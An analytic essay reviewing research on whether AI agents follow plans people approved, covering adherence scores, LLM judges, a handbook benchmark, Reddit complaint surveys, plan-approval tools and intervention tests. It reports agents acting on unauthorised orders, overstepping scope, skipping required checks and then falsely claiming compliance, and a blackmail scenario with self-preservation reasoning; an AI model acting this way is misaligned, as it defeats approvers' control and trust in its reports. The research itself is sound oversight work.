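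Contamination could raise or lower compliance. A model that remembers the fix has less reason to follow the steps, while one that has memorised successful runs may reproduce the steps from habit. Liu and colleagues see another sign of contamination in Devstral-small. Its performance fell relatively little when the plan omitted validation, so it seemed able to write correct patches without it. This evidence is weak because the runs under that plan still contained traces of validation. Devstral-small's phase fidelity was only 0.63 on the bugs it fixed, so it did a lot of unplanned work, probably including validation.

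The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's broken tool calls come from training that optimised for short-term reward. That explanation would matter a lot for understanding how training on results affects whether agents follow plans, but they did not test it.

### Using a language model as the judge

Phase labels are easy to assign and consistent, but they miss the content of a step. The alternative is to have a language model read the whole record. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called Goal-Plan-Action, which divides the evaluation of a run among several language-model judges, each with its own instructions. (Allison Jia, of the data company Snowflake, is not the Jia who trained Gemma3-1B on arithmetic.) One of the judges assesses only plan adherence.

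This judge receives the full record, minus repeated messages, along with a description of the agent system and examples of adherence errors. It first copies out the plan from sections marked as plans or, if there are none, from the agent's planning notes or to-do list. It may not use the agent's actions to fill gaps in the plan. This rule is sensible because a plan reconstructed from the actions would always match them. The judge then lists the deviations and gives a score from 0 to 3. To score 3, the agent must have completed every step and given an explicit reason for any deviation. A 0 means the agent omitted, reordered or replaced several steps without a real attempt to explain.

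In one of the example errors, the plan told the agent to find a climate report with its search tool, but the agent tried to open a file at a path it had not found through any search. A judge can catch this deviation, but comparing phase labels would probably miss it because both actions would count as navigation.

Jia and colleagues tested the judge on 59 records from a research agent that searches the web to answer difficult questions. After they merged the two middle scores, the judge's score matched the human score on 86% of records. On the original scale, the correlation between the judge's and human scores was 0.92. The judge's scores were fairly stable across five runs on the same records (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

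The judge was less reliable on individual errors. It caught 58 of the 65 adherence errors that people had marked in these records, but people had marked only 52% of the errors it flagged. The researchers point out that the human annotators missed some real errors, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below 48%. Someone using the judge would still need to check the errors it flags.

The treatment of replanning matters more for approved plans. When the agent writes a new plan, the judge starts comparing its actions with that plan and gives a top score only if the agent followed it exactly. A separate judge assesses whether the new plan was a reasonable response to what went wrong. Neither judge checks whether a person accepted the change. The search agent in these records replans after at most four tool calls, so it could move far from its first plan in small steps and still score 3.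 An audit of whether an agent followed an approved plan would have to keep comparing its actions with the original plan, or count every unapproved revision as a departure.

Giving credit for explained deviations creates a similar problem. An agent that skips a step and writes a plausible reason may score better than one that skips it silently, and the judge can use only the record to decide whether that was the agent's real reason.

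### Long rulebooks

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, which are harder to remember than a four-step plan. Unlike with a plan for a single task, the agent has to work out which procedures apply. But as with a plan, people have approved the procedures as the way to do the work, and some procedures require the agent to stop.

The benchmark has 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies, with mock email, chat and calendar services. The requests are short and ordinary, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Each task has its own version of the handbook, with different thresholds or approvers, so an agent can't rely on a policy it remembers. Programs check 824 criteria across the tasks, about 28% of which concern things the agent must not do. In a task about scheduling three exit interviews, for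 example, a calendar that started with 283 events must end with exactly 286.

Panavas and colleagues ran 30 model configurations four times on each task. On the July 2026 leaderboard, the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had led a month earlier with 21.9%, a score that rises to about 46% if one miss is allowed. Requiring every criterion to be met lowers scores sharply on long tasks. With an average of 12.7 criteria per task, an agent that met each one 92% of the time would pass about 35% of runs if its failures were independent. The geometric mean used for SWE-agent has roughly the opposite effect, giving a respectable score to an agent that skips half the plan. The strict score is the better guide when the missed step is an approval or a safety check.

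The researchers also read the records of failed runs and found four recurring patterns, though they don't report how common each one was. In the first, the agent followed a request it came across during the task instead of the handbook. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice president who wasn't one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one of those runs, it searched for the required authorisation, found none, and went ahead anyway.

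In the second pattern, the agent did the required check and then acted against the result. Claude Opus 4.8 had to confirm that a manager had approved a $7,500 item. It found the approval message and looked up the sender, the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. In its reasoning, it then misidentified the analyst as the company's financial controller, and it cleared the item. An audit that checked only whether the agent had looked up the approval would have passed this run.

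The third pattern was to skip the check and assume that it had passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an insurance request without opening the lab result, which had expired one day earlier. The fourth pattern was to claim compliance confidently, which happened at the end of nearly every failed run. Gemini, for example, reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Auditors therefore need the record of what the agent did, because the agent's own summary is nearly worthless as evidence.

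The automatic grading examines only the final state of the files and services, so an agent that skips a check can still pass if the check would have found nothing wrong.

### Exact procedures

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested models on plans with almost no ambiguity. They gave each model two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps, such as "S3 = S1 + S2", and told it to carry out every step in order. Across 15 models and 55,000 problems, average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

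For the ten models that usually wrote out their work, the researchers also checked each step against the model's own earlier values, so that one mistake didn't make every later step count as wrong. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

Much of this decline comes from trouble with arithmetic rather than from ignoring the procedure. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, and some were tiny. One model got through 52% of the steps before its first error when the researchers allowed errors of 0.1%, and 85% when they allowed 1%. Long chains of multiplication also produce enormous numbers. On problems where every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell less steeply, from 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest. The errors most like departures from a plan, such as skipping a step or using the wrong earlier value, grew from 22.5% to 36.3%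 of first errors. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models and don't claim that the results apply to agents using tools.

The study is more useful for showing what an audit would miss if it only counted step labels. Among outputs with the right number of labels, only 37% had every step correct, and 9% contained values for fewer than half of the steps. For Mistral-7B, a small model, 49% contained values for fewer than half. These outputs often restated the procedure without computing it.

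Correct answers were also unreliable evidence that a model had followed the procedure. Seven of the ten models got 12 to 20% of problems right despite a wrong intermediate step, although the checker used the first value a model wrote and so counted some mistakes that the model later corrected. The most accurate model overall, gpt-oss-120b, showed intermediate values in only 16% of its outputs. The researchers illustrate its early answers with a five-step problem whose inputs are 8 and 7. Algebra shows that one step has no effect on the result, which always equals the first input, so a model could get the right answer, 8, without doing any of the steps.

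### A high score without any influence

Low adherence is also common on other tasks. Oota and colleagues found that only 22 to 45% of trajectories on three benchmarks kept the declared structure. But an agent may score high without using the plan. Devstral-small mostly kept to the standard order even without a plan. A run in that order whose only extra work was running existing tests would score 0.93 against a plan the model had never seen. That is about the same as the 0.92 the model averaged on the bugs it fixed when Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to it every five steps.

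Plans affected how Devstral-small worked, even though it scored about the same with and without the plan. It wrote reproducing tests less consistently when the plan left that step out.

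## What users report after approving an agent's plan

User complaints show which departures from a plan people noticed and objected to, whereas benchmark audits count every departure. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. In 4,367 of those posts, they found 6,623 cases in which an agent did a delegated task in a way its user hadn't expected, and they sorted these into 23 categories.

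"Execution deviation" made up 11.5% of the cases. It means that the agent departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had accepted. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Another 13.0% were "instruction violations", where the agent broke an explicit rule about how to work, such as a requirement to run the tests first. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress.

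The 11.5% is an imprecise count of departures from approved plans. It includes cases where an agent skipped a step that the user expected but no plan mentioned, such as validating a fix. It also leaves out some departures. An agent that edits files outside the plan may fall under "unsanctioned scope expansion" (7.5%), and one that skips a step and then claims to have done it may fall under "execution misrepresentation" (10.3%).

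Users seldom complained that an agent had stuck to a plan for too long. The category for agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed had 35 cases, compared with 763 for execution deviations. Some cases of agents sticking to a failing plan were probably counted under running without progress, so the real imbalance may be smaller. Still, people who post about plans generally seem to want agents to follow them more closely.

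### How the researchers counted complaints

The language model GPT-5.1 labelled the failures in the posts. A post counted only if it described something specific that an agent did on a delegated task, the behaviour breached the user's expectations, and the model quoted an excerpt that supported the label. Its instructions excluded tutorials, general opinions and software crashes.

On a validation sample, the classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66, so nearly all the failures it flagged were genuine, but it missed about a third of the real ones. That trade-off is sensible for building a list of failure types, but less so for estimating each type's share of complaints, because the classifier may miss some types more often than others. For example, if it caught half of the execution deviations and 70% of everything else, the true share of execution deviations would be about 15%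 of complaints.

The posts would not give a failure rate even if every label were correct. Calculating one requires the total number of tasks people delegated, including those that went well, and few people post about those. Dividing the 4,367 posts by the full 163,487 would only give a share of posts about agents, not a share of tasks.

A follow-up survey by the same researchers found essentially no correlation, across all 23 categories, between a category's rank on Reddit and the share of people who had experienced it (Spearman's ρ = 0.03). For example, agreement bias, where an agent gives in to a user who is wrong, made up 1.4% of the Reddit cases, and circumventing security controls made up 1.3%. But 15 of the 17 people asked about agreement bias had experienced it, compared with 5 of 17 for circumventing security controls. The Reddit figures therefore establish that users do run into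 departures from plans and care enough to write about them, but they are a poor measure of how often this happens.

### What 73 users had experienced

The survey took place in July and August 2026. Its 73 participants used agents often, and 45% of them worked in software engineering. Each person considered five of the categories, reading a definition and a short scenario for each. GPT-5.1 had written the scenarios from real posts. In one scenario for execution deviation, an agent proposes to stop an app from creating two kinds of notification and to add a clean-up script for the user to run later. The user agrees, but the agent then runs a command that wipes the whole production database.

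Participants said whether they had experienced a given kind of failure, how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. In 187 of the 365 responses, they had experienced it. Participants were more likely to have experienced execution deviation than the three least common failures: security circumvention, gaming a measure of success (4 of 17) and exposing private information (1 of 14). Mittal and colleagues do not list execution deviation among the five categories rated significantly more or less severe than the rest. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the survey could detect only large differences.

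The categories that participants considered more serious tended to seem harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Execution misrepresentation was both severe and hard to notice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's closing report to find out whether it followed the plan.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who merely thought it could happen to them. The researchers compare this to a known pattern in risky choices, where people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have lived through. The difference in noticeability may also arise partly because people can only report deviations they noticed, so everyone in the experienced group had caught at least one. Reddit complaints are likewise limited to deviations that users noticed.

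*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that user reports can leave out problems the users didn't notice. Its participants worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained silent defects, then rated their confidence in the finished solution. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and gave a valid rating, their confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5. These defects were faults in the solution, not departures from a plan, but someone that confident has little reason to check whether the agent did every step.

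The severity ratings may also understate how much trouble failures cause. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues discarded everything the agent had done, redid the fix by hand, and rated the failure "slightly serious". This person now reads the actual changes before committing them instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another left an overbuilt change unmerged, rated the failure "not at all serious", and now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope. Users thus adopt plan approval partly as a remedy, after an agent has done something other than what they wanted.

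### The fall in adherence complaints

Mittal and colleagues group execution deviation and instruction violation with two smaller categories as "adherence failures". Over the 18 months, these failures fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of complaints, while the share about wasted resources and stopping too late or too early rose. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that users have responded by delegating larger tasks, which give agents more opportunities to waste time and money.

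This is plausible, but a share can fall without any improvement. If the number of adherence complaints had stayed the same over the period while all other complaints rose by 76%, the adherence share would have fallen by exactly the amount observed. If people were also delegating many more tasks by the end, adherence complaints per task would have fallen, but the shares don't show whether that happened.

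The mix of posters may also have changed. Complaints differ a lot between communities, and communities for people who run models on their own machines complain most about agents that never finish. More posts from these communities would be enough to lower the adherence share.

Users may have been watching less closely, which would be more worrying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Users who see fewer of an agent's actions will probably notice fewer departures from the plan.

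The trend also covers the whole group, and instruction violations are the largest part of that group, so agents could have become much better at obeying explicit rules while departing from approved plans as often as before.

### What approving a plan permits

Coding tools handle plan approval in broadly similar ways. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan, edit it in a text editor, or send the agent back to keep planning.

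Approval also changes what the agent may do next. The first option on the menu normally approves the plan and turns on auto mode. If the user started the session with permission checks disabled, the same option approves the plan and turns off further prompts. Users can also approve a plan by accident. Anthropic warns that pressing Shift+Tab, the shortcut for changing modes, approves the plan at this menu.

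In auto mode, the second model mainly checks shell commands and network operations, and doesn't review most edits to files in the project folder. It also treats limits that the user states in conversation, such as not deploying before a review, as reasons to block an action. But a limit can be lost if the system shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

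The second model can therefore help enforce an approver's prohibitions, but it is little help with required steps, because it has nothing to review when the agent skips one.

Cursor's *Plan Mode* documentation describes a similar process for another coding tool. The agent asks questions, researches the code and writes a plan, which the user can edit before clicking to build it. If the result isn't what the user wanted, Cursor recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. This is good advice when the plan was vague, but less helpful when the plan was already specific and the agent ignored it. The user has to work out which happened.

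Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, pauses after proposing a plan and offers a menu. Choosing "Confirm and implement" lets it proceed with the agreed scope and decisions. Viewing the entire plan is a separate option, so a user can apparently confirm without opening it.

Neither Anthropic's nor Cursor's description of plan approval includes an automatic comparison of the finished work with the plan, but a partial comparison seems feasible. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects and found that they most often contained implementation steps, file locations, and instructions for testing and validation. A program could easily compare the listed files with the ones the agent edited, and check the record of the agent's work for the planned tests. Whether such plan files affect outcomes at all is an open question, according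 to the study.

### How carefully people approve

People appear to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. *Waypoint* notes that engineers approved 82% of the plans successfully generated by HULA, a coding agent that requires them to approve a plan before it writes code.

These numbers are hard to compare, because a user who rejects a plan in Claude Code may be asking for a revision and may approve the next version. They also don't show how many people approved a plan unchanged, since a user can edit the text and then accept it. In the controlled study of *Waypoint*, developers did not intervene in 7 of 32 review sessions. But they knew the researchers were studying how they reviewed plans, so the share is probably higher in ordinary work.

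There is direct evidence that approving a permission prompt can mean very little. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a command meant to be obviously dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for commands like these.

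That figure does not apply to plans, because a plan usually comes once, before the work starts, while prompts interrupt the work repeatedly. The 39% rejection rate also suggests that many users read plans.

Some users, however, don't read much of the plan. Of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint*, six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or went straight through the review. One read at most a page before accepting. Another said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

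Skimming a plan can be reasonable for someone who expects to inspect the result. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. This person's approval was closer to permission to start than to agreement with each step, and a departure from the plan might not matter if the code was good. Some developers skim the plan and then also rely on it as a description of the work, which is riskier.

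"Approved" can therefore mean anything from agreeing with every step to just pressing a key. This makes the complaints on Reddit harder to interpret, because a user who skimmed the plan may miss a real departure from it or complain about an agent that followed it. One practitioner in the *Waypoint* interviews skipped a section of a plan and later found that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

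## Changing the plan to see whether the work changes

Changing an agent's plan and running the task again directly tests how much the agent depends on the plan. Records of past runs and user complaints cannot establish this.

### One step, two versions

Suppose one step in the approved plan for fixing a bug is to reproduce the bug by adding a test to the project's test suite. An experimenter writes a second plan that is identical except that this step is to reproduce the bug with a short standalone script. The bug report, the code, the model and its settings stay the same. The agent works on the bug 100 times under each plan, starting afresh each time. Someone who doesn't know which plan the agent had then counts the runs that contain a standalone script.

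Say there are 4 such runs under the original plan $z$ and 30 under the altered plan $z'$. The effect is

$$P(\text{script} \mid do(z')) - P(\text{script} \mid do(z)) = 0.30 - 0.04 = 0.26,$$

or 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 36. The plan clearly has some influence on this step. But the agent left the altered step undone in 70% of runs, so an approver who made this edit would usually not get what they asked for.

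The 26 points are also an average, so if the experimenter used many bugs, an agent could produce the same figure by always following the edit on about a quarter of them and never on the rest. Li and colleagues tested which of two useful records an agent looked up first. In one hotel-comparison task, the model looked up prices first whichever plan it had, even though it followed most other plans closely.

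The researchers tested pairs of plans that differed in a single passage, sometimes a single word, such as whether a hotel plan put ratings or prices first. They also ran each plan twice with identical inputs to see how much the outcome varied by chance. On the retail tasks, the two runs had different outcomes about 5% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna and 13% for GPT-5.4 mini.

Chance matters more when the experimenter starts from a run that went wrong, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt with no change. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agents' failures, restores the environment to the moment before a chosen action, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It then repeats the process with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the substitute. A test that changes the plan should likewise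 include new runs under the original plan.

### Deleting, reordering, corrupting or replacing a step

Deleting the plan is the easiest change because nobody has to write anything, but it can miss an agent's dependence on a plan that matches its default behaviour. That default can also depend on details unrelated to the plan. Li and colleagues took 40 customer-service tasks in which the agent chose between the first and last records in a list, and reversed the list. Without a plan, the share of runs that chose the originally first record fell by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The effect of swapping one plan for the other stayed between 96.7 and 100 points in both orders. For Luna on retail tasks, removing the plan that favoured the originally first record made a difference of 3.3 points in one order and 100 points in the other, so a deletion test could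 have found almost no dependence or complete dependence in the same model.

Redundancy also limits what deleting a single step can show. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing individual steps from a chain of thought revealed little about their roles, apparently because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps. A model may also write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore regenerated the later text until the idea stopped reappearing. In a fictional scenario where models choose to blackmail someone, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the choice. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove, but removing them had a much larger effect. A simpler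 measure that ignored reappearances had made all types of sentence look about equally important.

Reordering a plan has the advantage of keeping its content and length the same. It works well when both orders are equally sensible, as with the two records. The test also needs to measure the order in which the agent works. When Liu and colleagues moved patching ahead of reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-V3 fixed about as many bugs, but that doesn't show whether it patched earlier.

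Corruption means putting a mistake into the plan. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent relies on the step and $d$ the probability that an agent relying on it notices the mistake and rejects it. The agent then carries out the corrupted step with probability

$$r(1-d).$$

An agent that ignores the plan 70% of the time and never notices mistakes has $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0$. An agent that always consults the plan and catches 70% of mistakes has $r = 1$ and $d = 0.7$. Both carry out the corrupted step in 30% of runs, so the test can't be used to distinguish them, even though the approver would much rather have the second agent.

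In practice, a model that corrects an altered step can look as if it ignored the step. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing, then changed a digit in one of the written steps and let the model continue. They labelled a sample of 60 continuations by hand. The model carried the error through to a wrong final answer in 3.3% of them, so someone who checked only final answers would conclude that it ignored its written steps almost every time. But in 73.3% of the sample it explicitly pointed out the error and corrected it, which it could hardly have done without reading the step.

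How often a model rejects a mistake depends on how easily it can check. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small Qwen models a file-moving task in which files were locked and unlocked over time, so the models had to work out the current locks from the history of events. When they gave the models reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the models acted on it even though their own history contradicted it. The locks took more work to reconstruct than a three-digit sum takes to redo. So if an agent carries out a corrupted step, that is good evidence that it depends on the reasoning it was given, but if it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret.

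Replacing a step with an equally good alternative largely avoids the problem, because the agent has no mistake to reject. $d$ should then be close to zero and the result close to $r$. The experimenter needs to establish that the alternative is equally good, for instance by forcing the agent to use each version and comparing success rates and resource use. If the script takes twice as many actions as the test, an agent that declines to write it may just be avoiding the extra work. The agent's habits can also skew the result, so it helps to make the swap in both directions.

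### The first tests on written reasoning

These methods come from work on chains of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

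The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. How much the model relied on the reasoning was only loosely related to whether the reasoning improved accuracy. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, yet the model relied on it more than it did on several tasks where reasoning helped.

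The researchers also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and the model did no better than when it answered directly. It was about as accurate when they paraphrased its reasoning, which suggested that the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the phrasing. The model is very old and nobody had approved its reasoning, so the percentages have little bearing on current agents, but many later studies adopted the tests.

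### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested which sentences in a chain of thought affect the answer. They added a small random offset, between −3 and 3, to the numbers in a sentence, or deleted the sentence if it had none. They then cut the reasoning off there, prompted the model for its final answer, and recorded the probability it gave to $y^*$, the answer it had reached with its full reasoning.

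They did this twice, because a sentence may look unnecessary only when the sentences before it already support the answer. Let $C$ be the preceding text, $C'$ the same text with its numbers altered, $s$ the original sentence and $s'$ the altered one. With the question held fixed, the True-Thinking Score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big).$$

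For example, suppose altering a sentence lowers the probability of the answer from 98% to 94% when the earlier text is intact, and from 50% to 20% when the earlier text is altered too. The score is $(0.04 + 0.30)/2 = 0.17$. Zhao and colleagues treat a score of 0.005 or less as a sign that the sentence is decorative.

They applied the score to eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's sentences scored 0.005 or lower, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Few sentences had a large effect. When a small model based on Qwen-2.5 worked on problems from AIME, a harder competition, 6.4% of its sentences scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

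The score does seem to identify text that a model can do without. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its sentences, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains of thought. Its average reasoning on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but these numbers give 33%.)

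Another experiment suggests that models process high- and low-scoring sentences differently. The researchers took the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two kinds of sentence and added it to the activations on a corrupted sentence that the model had been ignoring. When they did this at the most responsive layer, Qwen-2.5 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases on one set of problems. A random change of the same size caused the switch in 4% of cases.

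But the score relies on corruption, so it has the weakness described above. In one of the paper's examples, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression and then checks the result. Altering the check so that its algebra is false barely changes the model's confidence in its answer. The check may have had no effect on the answer in the first place, or the model may have had good reason to disregard an obviously wrong line.

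Such a score is also hard to apply to approved plans, because a validation step that passes leaves the patch, and so the result, unchanged. The approver included the step for the runs in which it fails. A test of a plan should therefore check whether the agent carries out the step as well as whether the result changes.

### Replay pairing

Another way to study dependence is to look inside the model. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) did this with agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. Before each agent's second action, they asked it to list the physical actions it would take. The request and the plan then stayed in the agent's history for the rest of the task.

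Their method, called replay pairing, compares two histories. History A is the run as it happened. History B contains the same actions, observations and stated thoughts, but leaves out the request for a plan and the plan itself. Before each action, the researchers fed both histories to the model and recorded its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it reads. They discarded whatever the model wrote in response to B, so the two histories never diverged in their actions. The contrast between hidden states $h_A$ and $h_B$ is

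$$1 - \cos(h_A, h_B),$$

which is zero when the two point in the same direction.

For Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over 80 tasks and 15 layers, the contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. Across 20 tasks with the 8-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. In a smaller exploratory test on Qwen3-32B, which reasons before each action, the contrast instead grew, reaching about 0.13 by the last actions measured across 15 tasks with longer runs.

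Mehta and Datta warn against concluding that the Llama models forgot their plans after one action. In history A the plan is in the prompt at every action, and in history B the model never sees it. A test of forgetting would require the model to read a plan and later lose it, which happens in neither history.

The contrast may also fall because the agent has already carried out part of the plan. If the plan is to go to the fridge and the agent goes there, both histories now contain the trip and the agent's stated reason for it. History B therefore contains some of the same information as the plan. The histories also share more text after every action, which probably makes the hidden states more alike.

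The large contrast at the first action is ambiguous too. History A is longer, its words sit at different positions, and it includes a recent extra exchange with the user. An exchange about something irrelevant might also have produced a sizeable contrast. Mehta and Datta list controls that would help separate these effects, including filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases. They also note that the confounds could cancel each other out, so the contrast isn't an upper limit on the effect of the plan's content.

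Models that reason before acting are especially hard to test because they keep restating the plan in their reasoning. Removing the reasoning from only history B doesn't solve this. In one attempt, the two histories already differed before the plan appeared.

The same paper includes a more practical test. Agents on long tasks eventually run out of room for their history, so many systems drop or summarise old messages. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs with its full history. When the system kept only its standing instructions and the four latest messages, success fell to 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and adding occasional reminders of it gave 24.7%. The differences among the three shortened versions could be due to chance.

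The agent evidently needed something other than the plan, most likely the record of what it had seen and done. The plan might still have mattered to an agent with its full history, because a list of steps is hard to use without knowing which ones are finished. The researchers no longer had the task-by-task results, so they could not calculate intervals.

### Altered text that the model would not have written

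Macar and colleagues object that many experiments insert text that the model would never have produced. They tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences to the model's reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. The effects were close to zero when the sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning elsewhere. The effects were much larger when they sampled the model repeatedly at that point and picked a continuation with the intended meaning, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits would have greatly underestimated how much the reasoning mattered.

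However, models are not very good at reporting such edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought they showed to four open models and asked whether each had been changed. The models were usually only slightly better than guessing, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Without a warning, they were no better than guessing. The main exception was irrelevant sentences, which the models located in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions when told that one was present.

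A model might still adjust to an edit that it doesn't report, and Kang and colleagues found signs of this. They changed a number in one part of the sum, and the next number changed to match 21.1% of the time. When they fixed the model's attention pattern, which governs how much it draws on each earlier word, to what it had been on unaltered sums, the next number matched 73.3% of the time. With attention patterns from other altered sums, it matched 14.7% of the time. The model apparently relies on the written number in ordinary runs but relies on it less when the number looks wrong, so the experiment weakens the dependence it is supposed to measure.

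This is a serious problem for tests that insert errors. It is probably less serious for a choice between two good steps, because a request for a script contains nothing that looks wrong. Executors are also used to reading plans written by someone else, whereas foreign sentences in a model's own reasoning are unusual. The objection has more force when the executor wrote the plan itself. In that case, the experimenter can sample many plans from the model and choose two in which the step of interest differs in meaning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that a resampled sentence often repeats the original in other words, so it counts only replacements that say something different. But sampling leaves out any step the model would never propose, including some that an approver might want to add.

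### Scores that disagree with human judgement

A different worry is that the scores don't measure what their names suggest. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several of them with human judgements of whether a chain of thought was faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning had produced the answer. One score removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, it rated the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

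Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that is rationalising a guess is less able to. Among chains with correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful ones and 0.405 for those that people judged to be rationalisations. People can't see inside a model and may have mislabelled some chains, but the reversal also appeared in cases that the researchers labelled by adding a hint and seeing whether the answer changed. They also cite work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues in which related tests did worse than chance on cases built to have a known answer.

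These results are a good reason to distrust step removal as a test of honest explanation, but they weaken the experiment with the script less. An approver who edits a step wants to know whether the agent will do the new step, and the experiment counts how often it does, without inferring what the agent was thinking. The same doubts apply if someone uses the result as a general score for the agent's faithfulness, or applies it to steps that nobody edited.

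### Testing an approved plan

A sound test would start from the plan as the person approved it and deliver every altered version through the same channel. For the step about reproducing the bug, it might use these versions:

| Plan given to the agent | What a comparison with the original plan measures |
|---|---|
| The original, run again | Variation by chance |
| The original in different words | Sensitivity to wording |
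| An equally good alternative step | Dependence on the content of the step |
| The same text in shuffled order | Whether a coherent plan matters, beyond the extra text |
| No plan | Difference from the agent's habit |

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compared real plans with shuffled ones. Across four models on retail tasks, a real plan raised success by 7.2 points over a shuffled one, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4. The shuffled plan did no measurable harm compared with no added plan, so the gain probably came from the real plan's content. The study measured success, which should be recorded separately from whether the agent did the step. Li and colleagues found that agents generally responded strongly to a plan's priorities, but supplying a plan changed the same agents' success on full tasks by anything from −19.4 to +8.3 points.

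The test should cover several steps, including late ones. Li and colleagues found that a single sentence stating a priority could strongly steer their agents alone, so a large effect on one step shows that the agent obeys an instruction but not that it uses the plan's whole breakdown of the task. Late steps are harder to test because the runs have usually diverged by then. Where the environment allows it, the experimenter can restore a run to just before the step, as *ReplayRCA* does, and change the plan there. Any notes into which the agent has copied the old plan need the same change.

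It would also help to try the test on agents whose dependence on the plan is already known. The effect should be zero for an agent that never receives the plan, and close to 100 points for one that software forces to carry out whichever version it receives. If the test gets these cases wrong, there is little reason to trust its result for a real agent.

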